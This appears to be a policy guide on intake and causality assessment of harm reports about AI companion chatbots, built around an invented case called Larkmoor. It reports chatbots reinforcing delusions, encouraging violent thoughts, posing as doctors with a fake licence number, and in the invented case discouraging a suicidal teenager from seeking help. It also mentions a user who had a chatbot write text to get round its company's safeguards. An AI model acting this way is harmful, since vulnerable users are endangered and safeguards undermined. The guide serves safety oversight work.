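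The police could find the tip afterwards because the site had kept its spam. An intake office should also keep its spam, and publish an address where AI companies can disclose false reports their systems have sent. It should not reject a report just because the text looks machine-written. Many people use chatbots to draft letters, and companion users may be especially likely to.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) made it harder to complain in response to a rise of more than 3,700% in complaints about credit reports between 2019 and 2025. The agency blamed the rise partly on credit repair firms, social media influencers and AI tools acting for individuals (ABA Banking Journal, 2026). People must now read extra notices, attest that their complaint is true, and give identifying details (National Mortgage News, *CFPB warns consumers about filing credit bureau disputes*).

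In National Mortgage News' *Experts weigh whether CFPB database tweaks help or hurt*, lawyer Joann Needleman called the volume of duplicate and boilerplate complaints "overwhelming". Dean Kaplan, who runs a debt collection agency, expected the new hurdles to deter legitimate complaints without doing much about frivolous ones. Kaplan's concern matters more for AI companions, because few people would profit from reporting a chatbot in the way credit repair firms profit from using complaints as a business tool. The CFPB also moved to limit complaints from a single phone number or internet address. In a reporting system for AI companions, such a limit could block a school counsellor who reports on several pupils from the same office.

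### From screening to a request for evidence

If a reporter has said that someone is in danger now, a person should read the report at once, before any checks. A few people will tick that box falsely to get attention, but a wasted phone call is a small price. The other reports can go through five steps, with time limits that a small office could adjust:

1. Software holds back entries that repeat the same text many times, arrive faster than anyone could type, or contain only gibberish. It deletes nothing.
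2. Software compares each remaining report with earlier ones and lists likely duplicates for a person to review.
3. Staff sort the reports by seriousness. They read anything that mentions a death, a hospital stay or self-harm within one working day, and everything else within a week.
4. Staff call every reporter of a serious event who has agreed to contact, and a small random sample of the others.
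5. In serious cases only, staff ask for evidence such as a hospital letter or a chat log. If none arrives, they keep the report and mark the event as unconfirmed.

The software in the first step will make mistakes, so staff should regularly read a random sample of the entries it holds back. Suppose it holds back 1,000 entries in a month, and staff read 100 of them and find no genuine reports. They can then be 95% confident that no more than about 3% of the entries were genuine. But that could still be 30 genuine reports, and some of the people who sent them may need help. Staff should also search all the held-back entries for words such as "suicide" and "hospital".

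The operator should begin a call-back with a general question such as "Did you contact us recently?" If someone else used the person's name to file the report, the person can then say no. The operator should not mention a chatbot or an injury until she knows who has answered, because a user may have reported without telling the family. She can then read back the main facts to catch honest mistakes, such as a wrong date or a misspelled product name. An unanswered call is not evidence that the report is true or false.

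### Three reports of one event

Some duplicates come from the same person. One of the FTC's complainants wrote a second time after receiving no confirmation number. Others come from different people who know about the same event. In the invented Larkmoor case, a counsellor at the boy's school reports it on 5 June, three days after the mother, and a lawyer whom the mother has hired reports it on 18 June:

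| | Mother | School counsellor | Lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person affected | Son, 16 | Male pupil, 16 | A client's son, 16 |
| Product | Larkmoor, character Juno | "Larkmore" | Larkmoor |
| Event | Cut his arm on 11 May | Hurt himself "around the second week of May" | Self-harm on 11 May |
| Outcome | Two nights in hospital | Off school since | Hospital admission |
| Chatbot's reply | It understood, and asked him to stay and talk | Unknown | It encouraged him to harm himself |

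Software that looked only for identical entries would miss the counsellor's report, which misspells the product and gives no exact date. A better method is to ask how much more often two reports agree on a detail when they describe the same event than when they don't. Suppose that 80% of true pairs give dates within a week of each other, and 4% of unrelated pairs do. Agreement on the date then multiplies the odds of a match by 0.80 / 0.04 = 20. If agreement on the product multiplies the odds by 9, on age and sex by 18, and on the kind of harm by 4, the combined factor for the mother's and counsellor's reports is

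20 × 9 × 18 × 4 = 12,960

An office with 2,000 reports has about two million possible pairs. If 200 of these pairs are true duplicates, the odds that a randomly chosen pair is a duplicate are about 1 to 10,000. Agreement on the four details raises the odds to about 1.3 to 1, only slightly better than even. If the form also asked for the county, and a match there multiplied the odds by 19, they would rise to about 25 to 1. The form should therefore include this question. All these figures are invented, and the method assumes that the details are independent of each other, which is only roughly true. A person should review each likely match.

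The reviewer should link the three reports to one case and keep every account. The office can then count one boy harmed and three reports received. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms linked to AI, also separates reports from incidents. It stores DutchNews.nl's *Police say "homeless AI prank" has led to dozens of call-outs* (2025) as a report attached to an incident record, so that the same record can hold other articles about the pranks.

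The three reports may not be independent, because the lawyer may know only what the mother told her, and the counsellor may also have heard about the app from the mother. The counsellor's own observations, such as a bandaged arm or weeks of absence, do support the mother's account. The lawyer's version of Juno's reply is much worse for the company than the mother's. The lawyer may be exaggerating to help a lawsuit, or she may have read more of the conversation. Staff should record both versions and mark them as conflicting until they can read the chat.

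Wrongly merging two cases can do more harm than leaving duplicates apart. Two boys at the same school might hurt themselves in the same month after using Larkmoor, and merging their reports would hide the kind of cluster the office wants to find. Staff should be able to undo any link. They can ask the mother whether someone else may have reported the event, but they must not tell the counsellor that she has contacted the office.

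### How SaferProducts.gov handles disputed reports

SaferProducts.gov, run by the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), has detailed rules for reports that a company disputes. Members of the public can report dangerous consumer products on the site and read other people's reports. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Publicly Available Consumer Product Safety Information Database* (2021) allows all three people in the Larkmoor example to report, since it lists parents, school systems and attorneys. To be eligible for publication, a report must contain:

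- a description of the product and the name of its manufacturer or the company whose brand it carries
- a description of the harm or risk, and at least an approximate date
- the reporter's category (such as consumer or health professional), name and postal address
- a statement that the information is true to the best of the reporter's knowledge
- consent to publication

The CPSC never publishes the reporter's name and address. The statement of truth probably deters some pranksters, and CPSC's *Frequently Asked Questions* warns that the agency may take legal action against people who knowingly submit false information. But someone in the middle of a delusion could sign the statement in good faith, so a signature doesn't establish that the report is accurate.

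The CPSC sends the report to the manufacturer within five business days where practicable. The manufacturer can submit a comment and ask the CPSC to publish it with the report. The CPSC publishes the report by the tenth business day after sending it to the manufacturer, though the statute may allow a short extra delay if the company contests its accuracy. On this timetable, the Larkmoor mother's report of 2 June would reach the company by 9 June and appear online by 24 June, allowing for a public holiday.

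Anyone with evidence can challenge a report or a company's comment as materially inaccurate, meaning false or misleading about something that would affect a reasonable consumer's decision. If the CPSC agrees after publication, it has seven business days to correct the entry, add information or remove what is wrong. Under the rules, correction is preferred to removing a whole report. Reports that do not qualify for publication stay in the CPSC's internal files.

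A state could reasonably copy the burden of proof, the deadlines and the preference for correction. Other rules suit AI companions less well. The CPSC will not accept a report from anyone under 18 without the consent of a parent or guardian, which would exclude a teenager who is afraid to tell them. Its definition of harm covers injury, illness, death and the risk of these, but its examples, such as burns and suffocation, are all physical, so dependency on a companion would be hard to fit in.

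### What to tell the company

There are good reasons to let a chatbot company respond to a report. The company often knows things that the reporter doesn't, and it may be able to check which model the user talked to, whether a safety message appeared, and whether the conversation took place at all. It can also fix a dangerous fault before someone else encounters it.

Some users, however, fear retaliation. In a complaint posted by FedScoop, a ChatGPT subscriber who had accidentally deleted their account suspected that OpenAI refused to recover the data because they had earlier questioned its privacy practices. OpenAI said recovery was technically impossible, and the complaint contains little evidence of retaliation. But a user who depends on a companion may well not report harm if doing so could mean losing the account.

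The CPSC gives a company the reporter's name only with the reporter's written consent, and the company may use it only to verify the report. This protection is too weak for AI companions. A toaster manufacturer usually can't tell who reported a burn if the report has no name on it, but a chatbot company may store every conversation. It could then search for a quoted sentence, or for a character's name and a date, and find the reporter's account in minutes.

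Staff should ask reporters whether the office may share nothing about their case with the company, a summary without quotations or exact dates, or the full report, including the username. The office can hold a summary until it has several similar reports, which makes each reporter harder to identify. A state can also prohibit companies from trying to identify reporters who have not agreed to be identified, and from closing or restricting an account because of a report. If an investigation is likely, the attorney general should decide when to tell the company and should first order it to preserve its records.

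The office should store the company's reply with the report and check the reply too. If Larkmoor says Juno displayed a crisis number, staff can ask for the message and the time it appeared.

### Testing the chatbot

Staff can sometimes check an allegation about a chatbot's behaviour by trying to reproduce it. Journalists at the news organisation Spotlight PA did this and found false licence numbers on five sites, White reported. They searched articles and message boards to find 10 popular companion and role-playing chatbots. A journalist then chose a ready-made character, or described one that would act as a doctor, and presented made-up lists of symptoms. One character on Talkie, "Dr. Jenna", suggested depression and gave its medical licence number as "12345".

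An intake office can use a similar method, but it should begin with the circumstances in the report. For the Larkmoor case, a tester would:

1. Open a new account with the settings the boy used, and choose Juno.
2. Write the messages in advance, based on the mother's screenshots.
3. Begin without suggesting the harmful reply, then push harder in later attempts and note how much pushing it took.
4. Repeat each conversation many times, and save all of them with the date and the app version.

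How much a tester pushes the chatbot matters because pushing can cause the behaviour, as it did when the journalist told Replika's character that it was a doctor. Giving a false licence number was still a fault, but a different one from claiming to be a doctor unprompted. Staff should never try to reproduce sexual material involving minors, even to confirm a report.

Failure to reproduce a behaviour proves little, partly because a chatbot can answer the same message differently each time. Suppose that Juno gives a dangerous reply in 1% of conversations in which a user mentions self-harm. The chance that 50 test conversations include no such reply is

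0.99^50 ≈ 0.61

The tester would need about 300 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing the dangerous reply at least once. Yet if 10,000 users mentioned self-harm to Juno, about 100 of them would get it.

A new account also lacks the boy's history. He had talked to Juno since January, and its replies in May could have depended on earlier messages or on details the app had stored about him. The company may also have changed the model since then, perhaps because of a complaint. If a tester does get a dangerous reply, it shows that Juno can produce one but doesn't prove that the boy received it. If 50 attempts fail, the case record should state the number of attempts, the date and the app version, and leave the allegation marked as unconfirmed.

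## Linking a harm to a specific product

Suppose staff in the invented Larkmoor case have confirmed that the boy exists and that a hospital treated him for a cut on 11 May. They still need to find out exactly which chatbot and version he was using, and then judge whether it contributed to the injury. The order matters because a fault in one version may be absent from the next.

### What a product name leaves out

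"Larkmoor" is the name of an app, but several other things determine what its chatbot writes. The Larkmoor details in this table are invented:

| Layer | In the Larkmoor case | Why it matters | Where to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| App | Larkmoor, for iPhone | Other apps may have similar names, and a web version may behave differently | App store page, receipt |
| Character | Juno, written by another user | Thousands of people may be talking to the same character | Link to the character's page |
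| Company | Larkmoor Labs | It holds the records and can fix a fault | Seller's name in the app store, terms of service |
| Underlying model | Rented from a larger developer | Rival apps may use the same model | Usually only the company knows |
| Version | Model updated on 28 April | A fault can appear or disappear overnight | Dates of use, company's record of changes |
| Settings | Adult account, memory switched on | They can change which safety filters apply | Settings page, subscription emails |

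Characters cause the most confusion. Replika and Nomi require users to create their own, as White reported, while Talkie's ready-made "Dr. Jenna" had more than 37,000 "connectors". A dangerous instruction in a shared character puts everyone who talks to it at risk, whereas a private character may endanger only the user who created it, unless the fault is in the underlying model. Staff need the link to the character to tell these cases apart. They should also save the character's public description on the day the report arrives, because its creator can rewrite or delete it.

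Users can change a chatbot's behaviour in other ways too. One of the 19 people in the chat-log study that JCOTS summarised asked a chatbot for a message that would preserve its personality despite the company's safeguards, then pasted the message it supplied into conversation after conversation (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026, *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*). Another customer using the same app and model would have had a different experience.

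A brand name is particularly unhelpful when the company changes the model. The Human Line Project's form for relatives included a question about which platform the person had used, but not which model or version. Morrin and colleagues found that 68.1% of all the reports named ChatGPT. In the 86 reports that gave a month for the start of the harm, most of the harm began between April and September 2025. In April, OpenAI acknowledged that an update to its GPT-4o model had made it excessively sycophantic, and ChatGPT gained the ability to remember earlier conversations. Either change could have contributed, but so could the growing number of users. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, so it is a poor explanation for harm that began in August, but the memory feature remained. Investigators can't distinguish between these explanations if they know only that the person used ChatGPT and the month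 the harm began.

Even the conversations may not be enough to identify the model. Moore and colleagues could not tell which model nine of their 19 participants had been talking to.

Few reporters could name the model if a form asked, so it should ask for things they can see or look up:

- the app's exact name, and where the person got it
- a link to the character, or its name and a screenshot of its page
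- the dates when use began and ended, and the date of any sudden change in the chatbot's behaviour
- whether the account was free or paid, and whether it belonged to an adult or a teenager
- whether the person had written instructions for the chatbot or edited its character

Dates are the most useful of these, because staff can match them to the company's record of changes. But if a company gives a new version to a tenth of its users for a week, the date alone leaves a one in ten chance that a particular user had it. Many reports also lack dates. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) found that 32% of 943 reports to the FDA about medical devices that use AI gave no date for the event, compared with 21.9% for devices in general.

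### Batch numbers and device codes

Drug regulators have a similar problem with biological medicines, which are made in living cells. Two companies' versions of the same medicine can differ slightly, as can two batches from one factory, so a useful report needs both a brand name and a batch number. *Poor traceability of biologicals in UK ADR reporting* covers 6,108 electronic reports to the Yellow Card scheme. Only 38% had an identifiable brand name, and only 15% had a batch number. Reports elsewhere in Europe have identified the manufacturer far more often, so better systems can solve the problem of missing brand names. Batch numbers are harder to collect because they are printed on boxes that patients may have thrown away.

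Chatbots generally don't show users which version they are using. Medical devices set a better example. In the United States, most carry a unique device identifier, a code with one part for the maker and model and another for details such as the lot or serial number. FDA rules require medical software distributed without packaging to display this code when it starts or in a menu.

A state could require the same of chatbots. A button marked "copy details for a report" could produce a short code identifying the app version, the model version, the character and the safety settings at that moment. Reporters would not need to understand the code. The company would have to keep a record of what each code meant, which goes a little further than Oduro's recommendation that companies document changes to their models. Until such a law exists, staff will have to ask the company for these details, and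 they should record "unknown" if it doesn't answer.

### Getting the chat log

The chat log is the best evidence of what a chatbot wrote, and the best copy is usually an export, a file of conversations that users of ChatGPT and some other services can download from their own accounts. An export normally includes the harmless and helpful replies that people rarely screenshot, and often the time of each message.

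Staff should check which time zone the file uses. Suppose Juno sent the Larkmoor boy a message at 11.40 pm US Eastern time on 11 May. A server that uses universal time would record it as 3.40 am on 12 May, and a careless reader would conclude that the message came after the injury.

Some companion apps let users edit the chatbot's replies or regenerate them until they get one they like, and the exported log may contain only the final version. Staff should ask the user whether they edited or regenerated any replies. The log also doesn't show why the model gave a particular reply, which JCOTS explains is often hard or impossible to know.

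Screenshots are easy to obtain but also easy to fake, because anyone can change the words on a web page with tools built into the browser and then capture the result. Genuine screenshots can also mislead, because a parent scrolling through months of messages will pick out the alarming ones. Image files can also be hard to process, and Moore and colleagues left out some logs supplied in that form. An office can accept screenshots at first, then ask the reporter to open the conversation during a video call or record the screen while scrolling through the surrounding messages, but the best check is the company's own copy of the conversation.

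**Deletion.** Removing an app from a phone usually leaves the account and its conversations on the company's servers. Deleting the account may destroy the conversations, as OpenAI told one person who complained to the FTC. In 2025, OpenAI's stated policy was to erase deleted ChatGPT conversations within 30 days unless it had a legal or security reason to keep them. If Larkmoor had the same policy and the family had deleted the boy's conversations along with the app on 14 May, the company would have erased them by 13 June. The mother reported on 2 June, so the office would have had at most 11 days before the conversations were erased.

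**Parents and relatives.** Parents often find the chat log by looking at their child's phone. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents brought her to a London hospital with delusions and hallucinations. After confiscating her phone, they found thousands of messages to a chatbot, going back three months. Her doctors might otherwise never have learned about the chatbot. When the user is an adult, staff should ask the user to export the log. They should not encourage a husband to copy his wife's conversations in secret, which may be illegal as well as a betrayal.

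When the user has died, the family may not know the password, and the company may refuse to help. Most US states have a law on executors' access to digital accounts, but it can require evidence that the user agreed to share the content of their messages, and how it applies to chatbots is not well settled. The estate of someone the user harmed may also seek the chat logs. In December 2025, the estate of a Connecticut woman whose son had killed her and then himself sued OpenAI, alleging that the company had declined to provide his full conversation history.

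**Requests to preserve data.** For any death, hospital stay or suicide attempt, staff should ask the reporter on the first call whether they may contact the company, and if so send a preservation request that day. It should give the account name and the dates, and ask the company to keep:

- all messages, including deleted ones and alternative replies
- the character's description at the time
- the model version and settings for each conversation
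- any safety warnings the app displayed, and any internal flags on the account

A request from a health department may have no legal force, but an attorney general can often back one with a subpoena or a court order. Courts can order preservation on a very large scale. In May 2025, the judge in the New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to keep ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted. That obligation ended in September 2025, so it will not help families now. Character Technologies' bankruptcy adds another risk, since a company that buys the data may have different rules for keeping it.

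### Reading the log

Once staff have a log, they have a lot to read. Participants in Moore and colleagues' study had about 20,600 messages each, so reading one person's log at ten seconds a message would take about 57 hours.

Reading only the last conversation would be unwise. The median conversation in that study had 14 messages, and *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (2026) describes users who drift into delusion or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks. A reasonable compromise between speed and completeness is to read the first week and the weeks before and after each important event, and to search the rest with software.

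The software's results need checking. Moore and colleagues used a language model to find messages in which users expressed violent thoughts. It flagged 133, and two researchers who read them all confirmed 82. It also flagged 81 messages for suicidal thoughts, and they confirmed 69. The researchers had to revise their instructions repeatedly to help the model distinguish role-play from sincere statements. This matters a great deal on companion apps, where users may write fiction for hours. They also warn that such tools can miss euphemisms for suicide.

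### Two methods from drug safety

Staff can now turn to causality assessment. Drug regulators have many methods for it, and Mouton, Mehta and colleagues (2017), in *Interrater agreement of two adverse drug reaction causality assessment methods*, name two that are in frequent use. One is the WHO-UMC system, which the World Health Organization developed with the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden. The assessor weighs everything known about a case and chooses one of six categories:

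- **Certain:** the timing fits, nothing else can explain the event, and it eased as expected when the person stopped the drug. It is a specific, recognised reaction and, if there was any need to test this, it came back when the person restarted.
- **Probable:** the timing fits, other causes are unlikely, and the person improved after stopping.
- **Possible:** the timing fits, but an illness or another drug could also explain the event.
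- **Unlikely:** the timing makes a link improbable, and there is another plausible explanation.
- **Conditional:** staff are waiting for more information.
- **Unassessable:** the information is inadequate or contradictory, and staff cannot improve it.

The other is the Naranjo scale, which adds up points from ten questions. LiverTox, a US government reference work on drugs and liver injury, sets out the scoring. "Don't know" always scores 0. The last column suggests an equivalent for AI companions:

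| Original question | Yes | No | For an AI companion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Are there earlier conclusive reports of this reaction? | +1 | 0 | Have at least two published cases described this harm in detail and convincingly? |
| 2. Did the event come after the drug? | +2 | −1 | Did the problem begin after the person started using the chatbot? |
| 3. Did it improve when the drug stopped? | +1 | 0 | Did it improve after the person stopped, without other treatment? |
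| 4. Did it return when the drug restarted? | +2 | −1 | Did it return when the person went back to the chatbot of their own accord? |
| 5. Could other causes alone have produced it? | −1 | +2 | Could illness, drugs or events in the person's life have produced it without the chatbot? |
| 6. Did it return with a placebo? | −1 | +1 | No equivalent |
| 7. Was the drug at toxic levels in the blood? | +1 | 0 | No equivalent |
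| 8. Did it vary with the dose? | +1 | 0 | Did it worsen as hours of use rose, or ease as they fell? |
| 9. Had the patient reacted this way to similar drugs? | +1 | 0 | Had another chatbot, or this one, had the same effect before? |
| 10. Is there objective evidence of the event? | +1 | 0 | Did a clinician observe it, or does a record confirm it? |

A total of 9 or more means "definite", 5 to 8 "probable", 1 to 4 "possible", and 0 or less "doubtful". The maximum is 13, but a chatbot case can't earn two of those points because questions 6 and 7 don't apply. Nobody should ask a person to go back to a chatbot as a test, so most cases will also get no points for question 4. Those cases can score at most 9, so they would need full marks on every other question to be rated "definite".

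An office should decide in advance how to score question 10 of the Naranjo scale, which asks whether objective evidence confirmed the event, because most of the harms are psychiatric. *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance* (Lopez, Boccia and Sessa, 2026) describes an AI system that helps with Naranjo scoring. The system's rules class every psychiatric disorder as a symptom that the patient reports, which gets no point. LiverTox's instructions award the point if a qualified person directly observed the event. An office should follow LiverTox, because otherwise a delusion that three psychiatrists had examined would score the same on this question as one a neighbour had described.

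Assessors do not necessarily agree more often when they use a points system instead of judgement. Mouton and colleagues gave 48 suspected drug reactions to four experienced assessors. For each case, two used the WHO-UMC categories, which rely on judgement, and two used the Liverpool tool, a flowchart that adapts Naranjo's questions. The pairs agreed in 34 cases with the WHO-UMC categories and in 22 with the Liverpool tool. In a Spanish study of 225 suspected liver injuries, which LiverTox cites, two reviewers using the Naranjo scale itself agreed 45% of the time.

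A small office would probably do best to choose a WHO-UMC category for each case and use Naranjo's questions as a checklist, answering each in a sentence. Two people should do this separately for every serious case. The total Naranjo score can go in the file, but it should not determine the category.

### What is different about chatbots

People may turn to an AI companion because they are already developing the problem later reported as its harm, which doesn't usually happen with a drug and its side effects. Someone who is lonely, sleepless or becoming psychotic has good reasons to want company late at night, so heavy use before a crisis may be an early sign of the crisis rather than its cause.

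*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who already believed that online media were sending him coded messages when he entered a psychosis programme. Six weeks of medication brought limited improvement, and he began spending most evenings alone with a chatbot. A relative who knew only that he had delusions and often talked to a chatbot could easily assume that the chatbot use came first. The chatbot could not have started his illness, but it might have hindered his recovery. Staff should therefore assess the start of an illness separately from any later worsening.

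Other causes are common too. The girl in Aquilina's report had a runny nose, a mild fever, confusion and a week of total insomnia, and her doctors investigated her extensively for physical illness. But her beliefs resembled her conversations with the chatbot. She had asked it about past lives and ancestral practices, and its replies suggested that she had supernatural powers. In hospital she had delusions of grandeur and heard the voices of ancestors. An infection could have triggered the episode while the chatbot influenced what she came to believe. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a similar mixture of causes in a man in his 30s. Drugs caused his mania, but the chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradicted medical advice.

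An assessor should also distinguish a risk factor from an alternative cause, as LiverTox's instructions require. A history of anxiety may make a teenager more vulnerable to a chatbot's replies. The anxiety counts against the chatbot's involvement only if it could have caused the injury by itself.

A change after someone stops using a chatbot is harder to interpret than a change after someone stops taking a drug, because people seldom give up a chatbot and change nothing else. A family might take the phone away in the same week that a doctor prescribes medication and an employer grants leave, and any of these could explain an improvement. Some people get worse because they miss the companion, so a bad month after stopping does not rule out harm from the product. If a person goes back to the chatbot and relapses, staff should record the dates carefully, since this is the closest they will get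 to testing whether restarting the product brings the harm back.

Chat logs are a great advantage in linking a harm to an AI companion. They can contain the exact words a person read an hour before hurting himself, along with his reply, whereas nobody can watch a tablet act inside a patient. Logs may also show the order of events. For example, a chatbot did not cause a user to start hearing voices if his first message to it, in January, says the voices began in November.

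### What clinical studies have found

Assessors also need to know the published evidence, partly to answer Naranjo's first question. Morrin and colleagues analysed 185 reports, the largest collection of individual accounts. Eleven of the reports mention suicidal thoughts, and four describe a death by suicide. Among the 64 reports that said how long the person had used a chatbot, the median was 12 months. Nobody verified the accounts, and the researchers call the results preliminary signal detection.

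Moore and colleagues could verify much more because they had the chat logs. Delusional thinking appeared in 15.5% of the users' messages. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases. But the researchers relied on people who had reported harm and dropped logs without signs of delusion, so the study can't be used to estimate how often such conversations happen. Many of the 19 participants also came from a support group, and some of the logs came through the Human Line Project. The same people may therefore appear in both studies, so an assessor shouldn't treat the two studies as independent confirmation.

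Health records avoid some of this self-selection. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched notes from December 2022 to April 2026 on 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. They looked for AI-related words in the records of patients with a psychotic disorder, and two raters then read the notes. They found 28 patients whose chatbot use had apparently worsened their psychosis, or 0.013% of the 215,712. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use, and 17 had used a chatbot for ordinary things such as recipes.

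Of the 28 patients with apparent harm, 17 were having a first psychotic episode, but 25 had a history of taking psychiatric medication. The researchers judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 cases and had set off new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three. Most of the cases date from after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, which could reflect that model's reputed sycophancy or the growth in chatbot use.

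Researchers in Denmark searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for words such as "chatbot", according to Aarhus University's *New research*. The search included misspellings such as "ChatJPT", as PsyPost reported, and found 181 notes on 126 patients. Two researchers read the notes and identified 38 patients whose chatbot use seemed to have harmed them, in 11 cases by worsening their delusions.

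The Danish and Vanderbilt shares are not directly comparable, because the Danish count includes suicidal thoughts, eating disorders and other harms, while Vanderbilt's covers only psychosis. The Danish share is about 0.07%, roughly five times Vanderbilt's 0.013%. Counting only the 11 Danish patients with worse delusions lowers it to 0.02%, which is fairly close to Vanderbilt's. Both figures are probably too low, because a patient is counted only if a clinician asked about chatbots or heard about them and wrote it down. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the Danish research, called the cases "the tip of the iceberg" and attributed part of their increase over time to greater awareness among staff.

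Neither study establishes causation. Bergson and colleagues call for studies that follow patients forward in time and include their chat logs. For now, an assessor can fairly say that several clinical teams have described chatbots reinforcing delusions. There is less published evidence on self-harm, which affects the Larkmoor case.

### The Larkmoor case, judged twice

At first the office has the mother's account, her four screenshots and, let us suppose, a letter from the hospital, but not the log. The boy's self-harm came four months after he began using Larkmoor, so the timing fits. He improved after the family deleted the app, but he also began seeing a counsellor and stopped going to school. His exams, the loss of his best friend and his earlier anxiety might together explain the self-harm. Under the WHO-UMC system this is a "possible" case. Staff could mark it "conditional" while they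 wait for the log.

Then Larkmoor Labs supplies the full conversations. In this invented log, the boy's use rises from about an hour a night in January to five in May. Exams come up three times in four months. On 9 May he writes that he wants to hurt himself, and Juno says that it understands and asks him to stay and talk. The mother's screenshots show the same exchange. The next evening he writes that he is going to tell his mother. Juno answers that she would only take his phone away, and that he already has someone who understands. On 11 May, 40 minutes before the injury, he writes that he is about to do it, and Juno replies that it will be there for him afterwards. Juno never mentions a crisis line anywhere in the log.

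| Naranjo question | Without the log | With the log |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Earlier conclusive reports | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Came after use began | +2 | +2 |
| 3. Improved on stopping | 0 (counselling began too) | 0 |
| 4. Returned on resuming | 0 (not tried) | 0 |
| 5. Other causes | −1 | −1 |
| 6 and 7. No equivalent | 0 | 0 |
| 8. Varied with amount of use | 0 (hours unknown) | +1 |
| 9. Earlier similar reaction | 0 | 0 |
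| 10. Objective evidence | +1 (hospital letter) | +1 |
| **Total** | **2: possible** | **3: possible** |

The score rises by only one point, for hours of use, because no question covers what the chatbot wrote. Hours of use are weak evidence, since a boy who felt worse might well have talked to Juno for longer. The result now depends on question 5. An assessor who decided that the other pressures could not have caused the injury by themselves would answer "no", and the total would rise from 3 to 6, or "probable". Assessors often differ on this question. When Lopez and colleagues compared scores based on their AI system's evidence with those of human experts, agreement on question 5 was low (kappa = 0.27).

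An assessor choosing a WHO-UMC category can take into account what Juno said. The boy had decided to tell his mother, and Juno discouraged him the night before he was hurt. His exams and his lost friend may explain why he was unhappy, but not why he changed his mind about asking for help. The office is asking whether Larkmoor contributed, not whether it was the only cause, so "probable" is a fair judgement. A stricter assessor might stay at "possible" because the boy could have lost his nerve anyway, but "certain" would be wrong either way.

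A different log could also lower the category. Suppose it showed that the boy told Juno in his first week that he had cut himself the previous autumn, and that in May Juno gave him a crisis number every time he mentioned self-harm and urged him to wake his mother. The mother's four screenshots could still be genuine, but most assessors would choose "unlikely", or "possible" if the late nights had clearly made things worse.

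Staff should record the date of each judgement, the evidence behind it and the version of the product, and keep the earlier category on record when they change it. They should also use the name "Larkmoor" with care, because if the harmful replies came from instructions that another user had written into Juno, the finding may not apply to other characters. Babic and colleagues raise a similar point about medical devices, noting that a death during use of a device may not be due to the device, and that a death due to the device may have nothing to do with its AI. The FDA's database listed both deaths in their 943 reports as device deaths, though the reports contained no evidence that the device was involved.

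### Why a court may reach a different answer

"Probable" is easy to confuse with the standard of proof in a civil lawsuit, usually "more likely than not", but a court considers more than the link between a product and an injury. In a typical negligence case, a family has to prove that the company failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure was a cause of the harm and closely enough connected to it for the law to hold the company responsible. A causality assessment doesn't consider whether the company was careful. Lawyers can also demand documents and question witnesses under oath, so a court may see evidence that the office never had.

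Several recent lawsuits involve difficult questions of cause:

- A California man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT drove him deeper into his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide (Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*). Courts can award damages for making an existing illness worse, so his diagnosis would not necessarily defeat the claim, though it would complicate a causality assessment.
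- The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering the medication that was keeping her alive (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). If the log contains the schedule and she followed it, the route from the advice to the death is much shorter than in most suicide cases.
- A mother blames ChatGPT's design for the suicide of her daughter, who confided in the chatbot on the night she died (CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*). She would have to show what a safer design would have changed.

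No court appears to have decided, after a trial, that a chatbot caused a user's death. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle several families' suits, including the one over the 14-year-old boy's death, so those cases produced no ruling on causation. On 16 October, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents families, announced three new negligence suits against OpenAI, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

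In August 2025, a California couple sued OpenAI after their 16-year-old son killed himself, and both sides have relied on the same chat log. The parents quote passages in which ChatGPT discussed suicide methods with him. OpenAI replied that the full history showed he had been at risk for years before he used the product, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Both accounts may be accurate, but a court would still have to decide whether he would have lived if the chatbot had behaved differently.

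State enforcement cases may not need to prove that a product caused a particular harm. Kentucky's suit against Character Technologies rests on consumer protection and privacy law, and the state wants an injunction, civil penalties and the company's profits, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026). According to the complaint, a child mentioned her intention to kill herself more than 50 times, and the service never alerted her parents or directed her to help. The state can use this as evidence that the company misled parents about safety, whether or not an alert would have saved her.

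Lawyers on both sides will want the office's assessments. Each assessment should state that staff made it for safety monitoring, using the evidence available that day, and that it makes no finding about fault. Staff should avoid the phrase "caused by" in their notes. In the Larkmoor file they could write: "Probable contribution, based on the full log and a hospital letter. Exams and the loss of a friend may also have contributed. Model version confirmed by the company." A filed lawsuit should not raise the category by itself, because a complaint contains allegations. But if the complaint quotes messages that staff have not seen, they should ask for the log and judge the case again.

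## Measuring and reducing under-reporting

The mother in the invented Larkmoor case reported because she had read some of her son's messages, suspected the app and found the form. Many parents in her position would miss one of these steps, and the office would never hear from them. Under-reporting is the share of real cases that never reach the intake system. In the formula R = N × p × q it equals 1 − q, so an office that could measure it could estimate the number of real cases from the reports it receives. Nobody appears to have measured it for AI companions, and the best evidence comes from drugs and vaccines.

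### What medicine has measured

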